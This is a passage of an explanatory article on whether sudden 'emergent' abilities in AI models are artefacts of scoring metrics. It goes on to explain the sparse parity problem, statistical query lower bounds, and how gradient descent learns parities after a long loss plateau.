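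### Producing jumps in vision networks

The experiments so far removed jumps by replacing a harsh score with a gentle one. In the last set, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps by changing only the metric. They used networks that process images because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities in them.

They began with autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. The average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a new score, the share of test images with an error below a cut-off c:

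reconstruction score = (number of images with squared error < c) / (number of images)

For particular values of c, this score stayed near zero in the small networks and rose sharply in the larger ones, much like the published curves for language models.

Schaeffer used basketball players to illustrate this for Communications of the ACM. If 100 players each take 100 shots, and only those who make at least 90 count as successful, there may be just one success even though the average player makes 88. A tiny improvement could then bring many players to 90 at once. This jump in successes depends on the players having similar scores. If their scores ranged from 10 to 95, they would reach 90 a few at a time, and the number of successes would rise gradually. The same holds for the images, which is why the choice of c matters.

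Two further experiments used exact match, giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. In one, transformers classified sequences of handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets. In the other, a family of small convolutional networks, an older design for images, classified sets of digits. In both experiments, accuracy on single images rose gradually, but exact-match accuracy appeared to jump, and the jump looked sharper when the researchers plotted only a few of the network sizes.

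Miranda compared this to an interventional experiment, since the researchers changed one thing and the jump followed. The result proves that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models. The relevant evidence on that question is the rescored outputs of GPT-3 and LaMDA.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim

In the May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". They weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the published conference version. Both versions state that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that the paper is about jumps others had already reported.

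The published version lists other limits. The researchers could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied several of the best-known curves. They also accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and they knew of no studies on whether human judgement of an answer also has a threshold. They discuss a rival theory, in which the power law itself breaks at some scale and the resulting jumps are real. They think both explanations could be true, each for different abilities.

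Some of their public statements were less cautious. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer says that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. He adds that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that claim, because they smoothed curves for models that already existed, and nobody used the smooth curves to forecast a larger model's score.

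Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, makes a similar criticism in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. She considers the abilities still unpredictable because the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In the same article, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, credits the paper with separating the parts of multistep tasks but says that some jumps remain on single-step predictions and continuous metrics.

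### Whether the harsh score is the right one

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another score, but he thinks they can still be important. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary. Researchers also work to raise whatever score a benchmark reports, so he thinks the score should measure the behaviour people want.

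Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that one can instead ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. Miranda compares this to school, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets partial credit, because one slip doesn't mean the pupil can't do mathematics.

Wei writes that a smooth substitute score, one that gives partial credit, would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. His own team had found that the loss improves while accuracy stays flat, but this had not let them predict a jump from small models alone. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its computation, whereas some other behaviour was unpredictable even from models with half its computation. In later work, from 2024, Schaeffer took up the difficulty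 of forecasting test scores. Havlík reads Schaeffer's original paper as mainly a claim about prediction: if people call an ability emergent because it is unpredictable, and a continuous metric makes it predictable, they no longer have that reason to call it emergent. On that reading, the case is incomplete until somebody uses such a metric to make the prediction.

Wei also mentions tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. The exact-match formula can't produce such a curve from a steadily falling loss, because if p rises with size, p^L rises too, for any length of answer. So either the loss on the task went up for a while or the score depends on something the formula leaves out.

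The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in December 2023, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He accepts the mathematics and illustrates it with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height approaches a metre. He doesn't think that this makes every sudden ability a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed.

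The same formula, p^L, applies to a task with L steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. A 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this steep rise to the researcher's choice of metric, while Barak argues that it can come from the task itself, because a computer program with one broken step doesn't run, however it is graded.

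Partial credit also requires knowing what the parts are. In an addition problem, anyone can check each digit. For a hard proof or a large piece of software, people may not know how to divide the task into simpler pieces whose success they can predict, particularly if nobody has solved it yet. So even a perfect forecast of the loss might not show which new tasks a model with ten times the computation could do. The most important limit on the metric explanation is that it can correctly explain why a curve was steep but still be of little help before the jump, when a developer would want to use it.

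More recent work on long tasks has turned the formula round. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) asks how long a task a model can finish at a given reliability per step. If a success rate of one half is good enough, the longest task has H steps, where

p^H = 0.5, so H = log 0.5 / log p

H is between 6 and 7 at 90% reliability per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains in reliability that would look like diminishing returns on a short test can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

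The paper also found that real models don't have a constant accuracy per step on long tasks, and that they may correct their own mistakes. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) also describes the opposite tendency, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. It reports a result against the pessimistic reading of p^n, in which a model carried out MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, in a transcript of 196 steps. With a constant error rate and no corrections, a model would need to be about 99.65% reliable per step to finish a chain of that length half the time. However, the researchers made the model's arithmetic reliable by having it repeat the basic operations and compare the results.

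Barak's reply also gives an example that conflicts with both the view that the metric creates the jump and the view that an ability is simply absent until a threshold. When he and his colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, the error rate and the loss both dropped abruptly, so switching to the loss, the smoother score, did not remove the jump. Gradual progress appeared only in the networks' weights, where the connections to the relevant inputs grew while both scores were still flat.

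## The sparse parity problem and why it is hard

A panel has n switches and one light bulb, but only k of the switches work. Flipping any working switch turns the bulb on if it was off and off if it was on, whatever the positions of the others. A learner receives examples, each giving random positions for all n switches and whether the bulb is on, and must find the k switches that work. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) uses this picture to introduce sparse parity, where "sparse" means that k is much smaller than n.

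Formally, the position of switch i is a number xᵢ, either +1 or −1, and all 2ⁿ combinations of positions are equally likely. S is the set of working switches. The label y, which gives the state of the bulb, is the product of the coordinates in S:

y = χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S

Changing the sign of any coordinate in S changes the sign of y. The function is called a parity because y is −1 when an odd number of these coordinates are −1. The (n, k)-parity problem is to find S from examples when S could be any k of the n coordinates.

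### Why a near miss scores no better than chance

Suppose that switches 1, 2 and 3 work, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. The correlation between the guess and the truth is the average of their product over all inputs. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. Here the product is

(x₁x₂x₃) × (x₁x₂x₄) = x₁² x₂² x₃x₄ = x₃x₄

because +1 and −1 both square to 1. Switches 3 and 4 are independent and each averages zero, so x₃x₄ also averages zero. The same thing happens with any two different sets. The coordinates they share disappear, at least one other coordinate remains, and the average is zero. With E for the average over inputs:

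E[χ_S(x) χ_S′(x)] = 1 if S′ = S, and 0 otherwise

A guess with two of the three switches right predicts the bulb correctly on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right. Such a guess has zero correlation with the true function, and the two are called orthogonal. Looking at one switch at a time doesn't help either, because each working switch matches the bulb half the time, just as a broken one does.

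Most problems are easier to learn one part at a time. If the bulb were on whenever at least two of the three working switches were up, each working switch would match it 75% of the time, and a learner could find all three by checking the switches separately. Parity also doesn't allow the kind of partial credit that Schaeffer and colleagues gave in arithmetic, because the answer is a single bit and a nearly correct set of switches predicts it no better than a random guess.

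### Few examples, many candidates

With 50 switches, of which three work, there are

50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600

possible sets. Picking out one of them takes about 14 bits of information, and each label supplies at most one bit. A learner with a list of all 19,600 candidates could cross out every candidate that contradicts an example. A wrong candidate matches each label with probability one half, so after m examples an average of 19,599 / 2ᵐ wrong candidates remain. That is about 1.2 after 14 examples and less than 0.01 after 21.

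The table gives the same calculation for larger problems. The last column shows how many examples bring the expected number of wrong candidates below 0.01.

| Switches (n) | Working switches (k) | Candidate sets | Bits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 14 | 21 |
| 50 | 6 | 15.9 million | 24 | 31 |
| 100 | 6 | 1.2 billion | 30 | 37 |
| 100 | 10 | 17 trillion | 44 | 51 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of examples rises less than threefold, while the number of candidate sets rises almost a billionfold. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the number of examples needed generally grows like k log n. The number of candidate sets grows like nᵏ for a fixed k. Relatively few examples are therefore enough to determine the correct set, but finding it by trying candidates takes far longer.

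Of the 19,599 wrong candidates in the small problem, 141 include two working switches, 3,243 include one and 16,215 include none, but all of them are right half the time. A learner that receives only the accuracy of each guess therefore couldn't tell whether it was getting closer, and would need about 9,800 guesses on average.

### How little one average can reveal

Kearns (1998) proved in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* that asking for averages other than the accuracy of a guess doesn't help a learner much. He was looking for ways to learn from data with some wrong labels, using the overall statistics of a large sample rather than individual examples.

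In his model, the learner submits statistical queries instead of receiving examples. Each query consists of a function q(x, y) and a tolerance τ. The learner might use one to estimate how often switch 7 matches the bulb. An oracle, an imaginary source of answers, returns any number within τ of the true average of q. With real data, averaging q over about 1/τ² examples gives this precision. The argument below uses Barak and colleagues' version, in which q takes values between −1 and 1.

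The label is always +1 or −1, so any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x) y

a(x) = [q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] / 2

b(x) = [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)] / 2

The query's average is E[a(x)] + E[b(x) χ_S(x)]. The first term does not depend on S, so the query can give information about S only through the second term, the correlation between b and the true parity. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, credits this decomposition to Bshouty and Feldman.

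Because the parities are orthogonal, they behave like perpendicular axes. The function b is like an arrow of length at most 1, and its correlations with the parities are its coordinates along those axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the coordinates cannot add up to more than the squared length of the arrow:

sum over all S of E[b(x) χ_S(x)]² ≤ E[b(x)²] ≤ 1

If M parities each have a correlation with b larger than τ in absolute value, the squares of those correlations add up to more than Mτ², so M is less than 1/τ².

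Now suppose that the oracle answers every query with E[a(x)], the value it would have if the label were pure noise. The rules allow this for every parity whose correlation with b is no larger than τ, which means all but at most 1/τ² of them. Each query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and T queries eliminate at most T/τ². Writing C(n, k) for the number of candidate sets, a learner that is certain to find S needs

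T / τ² ≥ C(n, k) − 1

For a fixed k, the right-hand side grows like nᵏ. Each answer takes about 1/τ² examples, so T/τ² is roughly the number of queries multiplied by the number of examples averaged for each. The statistical query (SQ) bound sets a lower limit on this product, so a learner can make many rough queries or a few precise ones, but not just a few rough ones.

The bound is low for small problems. With three working switches out of 50 and a tolerance of 0.1, each query eliminates at most 100 candidates, so the learner needs at least 196 queries. At a tolerance of 0.01, the bound falls to two queries. With ten working switches out of 100, the learner would need at least 1.7 billion queries even at a tolerance of 0.01.

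Exhaustive search shows that the bound can't be raised much. A learner can ask for the correlation between the label and each candidate parity, with a tolerance of 0.4. The query for the correct candidate returns at least 0.6 and the others return at most 0.4, so one query per candidate is enough to identify the correct parity.

Kearns's proof covers parities of any size, of which there are 2ⁿ. He showed that if S is chosen at random, the true answer to any fixed query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺², so it is nearly the same for almost every S. The proof holds however much computing time the learner has, because the answers don't contain enough information to identify S.

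*Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994), by Blum, Furst and colleagues, extended this work after Kearns first presented it at a conference. It defined the SQ dimension of a class of functions as the largest d such that the class contains d functions with pairwise correlations of at most 1/d in absolute value. As Reyzin states their theorem, learning such a class takes at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. Different parities have zero correlation, so d is at least C(n, k), which gives the same bound as before up to a factor of about two.

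### From queries to gradients

Gradient descent also works with averages. If a network outputs f(x) and its loss is ½(f(x) − y)², the average slope of the loss with respect to a parameter w is

∂L/∂w = E[f(x) ∂f(x)/∂w] − E[y ∂f(x)/∂w]

This is the same split as in a statistical query. The average that contains f(x) depends only on the network and its inputs, so only the correlation between y and ∂f(x)/∂w can reveal which switches work. Each slope is the answer to one query, so each training step gives r answers for a network with r parameters. Rounding and random variation between batches limit how precise those answers are. Edelman and colleagues restate the bound as a trade-off between data, network width, training time and luck.

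Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient depends on the target. They imagined drawing the target at random from a set H of orthogonal functions and calculated how far its gradient would typically be from the average gradient over H. With G² as an upper limit on the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output, they proved that

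variance of ∇L over targets in H ≤ G² / |H|

where |H| is the number of functions in H. For three working switches out of 50, the part of the gradient that depends on S therefore has a typical length of at most G/140. Averaging over B examples leaves a random error of roughly G/√B, so a batch would need about 19,600 examples before the error became as small as the signal.

The inequality holds for differentiable networks of any depth or width, although G may differ between networks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on parities that could involve any number of the inputs, and accuracy stayed at chance once there were about 30 inputs.

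The SQ oracle's errors can be as unhelpful as possible, whereas batch noise is random. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, obtained a similar limit with random noise, for gradient descent on the full data distribution or on very large batches. With a network size, noise level and number of steps polynomial in n, this kind of training can learn a randomly chosen k-parity only if k stays constant as n grows. The problem can still be feasible when k is small. For k = 3, the minimum computation grows roughly as the cube of n, which a computer can easily handle, but each extra working switch multiplies it by about n. A network that searched blindly through its weights could take much longer, with a time exponential in n even for small k.

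### Solving the equations directly

None of this makes parity hard for every algorithm. Let bᵢ be 0 if switch i is at +1 and 1 if it is at −1, let z encode the label in the same way, and let sᵢ be 1 if switch i works and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns s₁ to sₙ:

s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ = z (mod 2)

Slightly more than n examples are usually enough to determine every sᵢ. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together to remove unknowns, solves the resulting equations in about n³ steps, whatever k is. For three working switches out of 50, this is not much faster than trying all 19,600 candidates. For ten out of 100, it takes about a million steps, compared with 17 trillion candidates.

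The SQ bound doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination because the method uses individual examples exactly. Wrong labels ruin it for the same reason. If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that 50 equations are all correct is about 1 in 190, and for 100 equations it is about 1 in 38,000. Drawing fresh examples until every label in the set is correct therefore takes exponentially longer as n grows. The same noise changes averages much less. The correlation between the true parity and the label falls only from 1 to 0.8, and the correlations between the other parities and the label stay at zero.

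Researchers widely believe that any algorithm needs about n raised to a power proportional to k steps to learn a sparse parity from noisy labels, but nobody has proved it. Barak and colleagues trace the conjecture to Alekhnovich in 2003 and note that several cryptographic schemes rely on it. Proofs exist only for restricted learners, such as those limited to statistical queries. In 2017, Kol, Raz and Tal proved a limit for learners that process a stream of examples with too little memory to store them.

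The general conjecture doesn't follow from the statistical query (SQ) bound. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman showed this in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000), with an algorithm that learns noisy parities in slightly less than exponential time. The algorithm is efficient when the parity depends only on bits among roughly the first log n × log log n, a problem that no efficient SQ algorithm can solve.

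### Precise gradients and small batches

Gradient descent can get around the bound if its gradients are precise enough. Unlike an average over thousands of examples, the gradient from a single example can carry nearly all the information in that example. Abbe and Sandon used this to design a network that imitates any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, when trained on one example at a time. They had to choose its connections and starting weights specially.

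*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the power of gradient descent depends on the batch size, b, and the rounding error in each gradient entry, ρ. If bρ is less than 1/8, gradient descent on some specially built network can match any learner with access to examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries. With a rounding error of 0.001, the first condition holds for batches of fewer than 125 examples, and the second only for batches well into the millions. The results do not settle what happens between these two ranges.

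Many ordinary training runs use batches of fewer than 125 examples, so the SQ bound does not prove that they must be slow. The bound may still apply to them, because ordinary networks start from random weights and nothing in their design would lead them to solve equations modulo 2. This assumption is plausible, but it is weaker support than a theorem.

### When the working switches are fixed in advance

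The SQ bound implies that every SQ algorithm does badly on some parity, but not that any particular parity is hard, since a program could have the answer to that one built in. For sparse parities, symmetry mostly removes this limitation. A network with ordinary random starting weights treats all switches alike, so if it typically fails on a random set of three, it will typically fail on switches 1, 2 and 3 too.

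The symmetry argument doesn't apply when all n switches work, because there is only one such set. Yet networks also struggle with this full parity, and Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved a result that covers it in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Such a network can represent any parity exactly with k + 1 hidden neurons, so the question is whether training can find the right weights.

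Shoshani and Shamir used a loss equal to minus the correlation between the network's output and the label. This loss is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that reproduces the parity. The weights start at random Gaussian values, and each training step adds new Gaussian noise. Unless the width or the number of steps is exponentially large in k, the final loss is almost certainly within e^(−k/18) of zero.

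The proof uses the fact that, for random weights, the correlation between a parity and whether a neuron is active is typically exponentially small in k. The useful part of the gradient is therefore tiny, and the added noise moves the weights at random. But the result depends on the kind of network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its inputs one at a time, can learn the full parity.

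The theorem of Shoshani and Shamir also requires k to be at least 72 times the logarithm of a quantity that grows with the network's width, the number of inputs and the length of training. If that quantity were 1,000, k would have to be about 500. The theorem therefore doesn't cover three working switches out of 50, for which the best theoretical guide is still the count of 19,600 candidates.

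## How gradient descent learns a parity behind a flat loss curve

Ordinary neural networks learn small sparse parities far sooner than a blind search through their weights would. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on the problem and then worked out how training finds the working switches. In most runs the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly. They argue that the network was making progress throughout the flat stretch, because the weights on the working switches were drifting away from the other weights, but not yet by enough to change its answers. This is the third view of sudden gains, and researchers have proved part of it for the parity problem.

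### Fifteen kinds of network

The networks received fresh random examples at every step, so none could succeed by memorising its data. Six of the 15 architectures had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. Each neuron computed a weighted sum of the inputs, z, and passed it through an activation function, either ReLU or the power zᵏ. Other architectures used unusual activation functions, such as a sine wave, which lets a single neuron represent a parity. If the neuron's weights are 1 on the working switches and 0 on the rest, flipping any working switch changes the weighted sum by 2. That is half the period of a sine wave with period 4, so the output changes sign. One architecture, the PolyNet, multiplied k weighted sums together.

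Barak and colleagues varied the number of switches (10, 20 or 30), how many of them worked (two, three or four), the batch size (from 1 to 1,024), the loss function and the distribution of the starting weights. A combination counted as a success if at least five of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy with at least one of the step sizes they tried. All 15 architectures succeeded in every combination. Transformers and networks of the minimum possible width also learned parities, but less reliably with very small batches.

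A network can't reach 100% accuracy by luck, so five good runs out of 25, at the best of several step sizes, is a meaningful standard. With four working switches out of 30, only one of the 27,405 possible sets of four scores above chance.

The number of steps before a network succeeded grew roughly as

n^(αk)

where α is a constant that depends on the architecture. This has the same form as the SQ bound, in which the work grows like nᵏ, and that is the sense in which the paper's title places the networks "near the computational limit". The resemblance leaves room for large differences. With 30 switches, k = 4 and α = 1.5, the formula gives a number 900 times larger than with α = 1. The largest n in this set of experiments was also only three times the smallest, which is a narrow range for fitting a power law.

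Nearly every architecture showed a plateau followed by a sharp drop in loss. The exceptions were the networks with 100 and 1,000 neurons and the activation zᵏ, which learned the parity without a plateau. This is probably because expanding zᵏ produces the product of every combination of k inputs, so a wide layer of these neurons already contains every candidate parity in some random mixture, and training can start strengthening the right one immediately.

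### Why random search doesn't fit the results

Barak and colleagues give four observations that conflict with the idea that the network finds the right input bits by luck. If it did, random variation between batches would push the weights around aimlessly until the network happened on those bits, and the loss curve would also stay flat and then suddenly drop.

The time the networks took to learn a parity depended on k, the number of bits in it, although nothing in an ordinary ReLU network favours parities of few bits. Thirty input bits contain 4,060 sets of three but about a billion sets of any size. A random search through the weights should therefore take time exponential in n, the total number of input bits, but the networks were far faster.

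No run succeeded early. If training were a search that tried a random candidate at each step, the chance of success would be the same every time, and almost 10% of runs would finish within the first tenth of the average time. Instead, runs seemed to need a certain amount of progress before they could succeed.

Convergence times also depended heavily on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different random examples had similar loss curves and convergence times, while runs from different starting weights varied much more. If training found the parity through a random search driven by batch noise, changing the examples should have mattered most.

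Finally, the exponent of the power law increased at larger n. Random search over sets of k switches would take about nᵏ steps at every n, so a graph of time against n on logarithmic axes would be a straight line. The measured curves bent upwards, which is evidence against random search. The bend also means that we can't safely extrapolate the network's efficiency from 30 switches to 300.

The lack of early successes and the importance of the starting weights are the strongest evidence because they concern individual runs and don't depend on fitting a curve, but neither shows how the network does find the switches.

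### The signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues found the answer in the gradient at the very start of training. Their simplest example is a single ReLU neuron with the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. With the correlation loss, minus the label times the output, the average slope with respect to weight wᵢ is

∂L/∂wᵢ = −E[y xᵢ A(x)]

where A(x) is 1 if the neuron is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive, and 0 if it isn't.

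The slope for weight i depends on the product y xᵢ, where the label y is the product of the k working switches. If switch i is one of them, multiplying by xᵢ removes it, because xᵢ² is 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 switches. If switch i is broken, multiplying by xᵢ adds it and gives a product of k + 1 switches. Each slope therefore measures how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with the resulting product, which is also a parity. Correlations with parities are called Fourier coefficients.

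If all the weights start at one, the neuron is active whenever more switches are at +1 than at −1. A(x) is then half the majority function plus a constant, where the majority function is +1 or −1, whichever value is more common among the switches. The majority is somewhat correlated with any single switch but only very weakly with a product of several. The coefficients therefore tend to shrink as the parity includes more switches, at least while it contains only a small share of them, so the relevant weights get larger gradients than the irrelevant ones.

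With n = 5 and k = 2, we can check this by counting. Suppose switches 1 and 2 work, so y = x₁x₂. The slope for w₁ is minus the average of x₂A(x), and the slope for w₃ is minus the average of x₁x₂x₃A(x). The neuron is active on 16 of the 32 possible inputs, and the table gives the sum of each product over those 16.

| Switches at +1 | Number of inputs | Sum of x₂ | Sum of x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
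| 3 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All active inputs | 16 | 6 | −2 |

Dividing by 32 gives a slope of −6/32 = −0.1875 for w₁ and, by symmetry, for w₂. The slopes for w₃, w₄ and w₅ are 2/32 = 0.0625. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises the two relevant weights to 1.1875 and lowers the other three to 0.9375. A single ReLU neuron can't represent this parity however long it trains, but its first gradient still identifies the working switches.

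The Fourier gap is the difference in magnitude between the relevant and irrelevant coefficients. Barak and colleagues define a function as having a Fourier gap of γ at a set S if its coefficient for S with any one element removed is at least γ larger in magnitude than its coefficient for S with any one outside element added.

For the majority of an odd number of inputs and an even k, the known formula for the coefficients gives a simple ratio:

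irrelevant gradient / relevant gradient = (k − 1) / (n − k)

In the example this is 1/3, which agrees with 0.0625 / 0.1875. For fixed k and large n, almost all of the gap comes from the relevant coefficient, and it shrinks as

γ ≈ c × n^(−(k−1)/2)

where c depends only on k. As with a statistical query of tolerance γ, a learner needs around 1/γ² examples to see the gap. That is about n^(k−1), multiplied by a factor of log n to get all n coordinates right at once.

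The next table applies the exact formula to 51 switches. The last column gives the number of examples at which the random error in each slope shrinks to the size of a relevant weight's slope. Reliably sorting all 51 switches into relevant and irrelevant takes dozens of times more examples.

| Working switches (k) | Gradient on a relevant weight | Gradient on an irrelevant weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
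| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 94 million |

This also connects the Fourier gap to the SQ bound. Each example contributes to n slopes, one for each weight of the neuron, so n^(k−1) examples supply about nᵏ numbers, which is the amount of work the bound requires. Gradient descent is therefore consistent with the bound, and it uses its averages almost as efficiently as any method restricted to averages can.

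The examples can be spread over many small batches. The useful part of the gradient adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part partly cancels and grows only as the square root of that number. With four working switches and batches of 32, the steady drift in the relevant weights would be as large as their random movement after about 12,000 steps. This rough calculation assumes that the gradient keeps pointing the same way while the weights move. If it does, the network needs a minimum amount of data before it can succeed, which would explain why no run finished early.

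The simple argument fails when k is odd. The majority function changes sign when all its inputs do, but a product of an even number of inputs doesn't, so the two have zero correlation. With three working switches, the slope for every weight therefore averages to zero. Adding a constant, called a bias, to the neuron's weighted sum breaks this symmetry and can restore a signal. The experiments did succeed with three working switches.

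### What the gap proves about ordinary networks

Barak and colleagues used the Fourier gap to prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can learn a sparse parity when k is even. In their proof, each weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, rather than all starting at 1. The coefficients stay the same size because flipping a weight's sign has the same effect as swapping the labels on that switch's two positions. The hidden layer needs a width of about 2 to a power proportional to k, regardless of the number of switches.

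The proof uses batches of about nᵏ examples, which are large enough for the first gradient step to separate the input bits that determine the parity from the irrelevant ones. The remaining steps combine the hidden neurons into a parity, which is easier. Because the first step does the search, the theorem shows that the network learns but doesn't address a long plateau. Most of the experiments used far smaller batches.

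Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, put the proof's total requirement at about n^(k+1) examples, n² times more than the gap suggests. They proved that a modified form of gradient descent needs only about n^(k−1) examples, and they believe theirs was the first gradient-based method shown to match the statistical query (SQ) lower bound for general k.

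Their network uses the activation zᵏ, with weights that again start at +1 or −1. The average gradient on an irrelevant weight is exactly zero, because the activation's slope is proportional to z^(k−1), which expands into products of at most k − 1 inputs. These can't correlate with the label times the irrelevant input, which is a product of k + 1 inputs. The average gradient on a relevant weight is, up to sign, k! times the product of the neuron's other relevant weights.

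Kou and colleagues also replaced each slope with its sign, +1 or −1, or with 0 if its size was below a cut-off. The cut-off removes most of the noise on the irrelevant weights, which then shrink because the training rule pulls all weights towards zero. Using only the sign makes the relevant weights move at the same speed in every neuron.

The result is easy to write out for k = 2. Four neurons carry the four combinations of signs on switches 1 and 2, and the network adds the outputs of the two whose signs agree and subtracts the other two:

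2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

This is always 8 times the correct label. For larger k, the ideal network has 2ᵏ neurons and outputs k! × 2ᵏ times the label. Kou and colleagues proved that training comes close to this network in a number of steps that grows only like log n, using about n^(k−1) examples per step. However, the designer has to know k in advance to choose the activation.

### A plateau with an exact solution

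To prove that a plateau occurs, Barak and colleagues used a simpler network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the inputs into k blocks of equal size, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums together. Each block contains exactly one working switch, which makes the problem easier than an ordinary sparse parity because the working switches are already separated. With four blocks of 100 inputs, there are 100 million candidate sets, compared with about a billion if the four working switches could be anywhere among the 400 inputs.

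Call the weights on the working switches v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄. The blocks are independent of one another, so the average of the label times the output is the product of four separate averages. Within a block, every input except the working switch averages out, and only its weight remains. The average correlation loss is therefore

L = −v₁v₂v₃v₄

The gradient is zero for an irrelevant weight and −v₂v₃v₄ for the relevant weight v₁. Each relevant weight grows at a rate set by the product of the other relevant weights, so it grows slowly while they are small.

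Now let all the weights start at 1, and let the steps become so small that training is continuous, which mathematicians call gradient flow. The relevant weights stay equal to each other, and their common value v grows at a rate equal to its own power k − 1:

dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k = 4 the rate is v³. Under that rule 1/v² falls at a constant speed of 2, so

1/v² = 1 − 2t, or v = 1/√(1 − 2t)

The weight becomes infinite at t = 0.5. It reaches 2 after 75% of that time (t = 0.375) and 10 after 99% (t = 0.495).

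The value 10 matters because the other 99 weights in the block are all still 1. Their inputs are random, so together they add a random number with a typical size of √99, or about 10, to the weighted sum. While v is much smaller than 10, the sign of the sum depends mostly on these irrelevant inputs rather than on the working switch.

If q is the chance that a block's sum has the wrong sign, the network is wrong when an odd number of blocks are wrong. This gives an error rate of

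error = ½ [1 − (1 − 2q)ᵏ]

The following table combines this formula with the growth of v, using a normal approximation for the random part of each sum.

| Relevant weight (v) | Share of the time to divergence | Chance that one block has the right sign | Error rate of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 54% | 49.998% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 49.97% |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 48.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 39% |
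| 20 | 99.75% | 98% | 8% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.5% |

Between the first row and the second, the relevant weights double, but the error rate falls by less than a thirtieth of a percentage point. Three quarters of the way through, a test would need about 2.4 million questions for the network's advantage over guessing to equal the test's random error. The progress is detectable in principle, but not with a test of ordinary size.

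Even a single block has a plateau. It improves only from 54% to 58% in the first three quarters of the time, because v grows slowly at first and then very fast. Multiplying four blocks exaggerates this plateau.

Barak and colleagues' theorem states this for any k of at least 3. Let m be the number of inputs in each block, and let T(ε) be the time at which the error rate reaches ε. Then

T(0.49) / T(0) ≥ 1 − O(m^(1−k/2))

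Here O(…) means at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. Lowering the error rate from 50% to 49% takes nearly all of the time needed to reach perfect accuracy. With k = 4, multiplying the block size by 100 makes the share of time spent after that point roughly 100 times smaller. The change therefore gets narrower as the system grows, which is what physicists look for in a finite system with a phase transition.

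The plateau also takes up a larger share of the time as k grows. In blocks of 100 inputs, v reaches the noise level of 10 after 90% of the time to divergence when k = 3, and after 99.99% when k = 6. When k = 2, v grows exponentially and does not diverge in finite time, which is why the theorem excludes that case.

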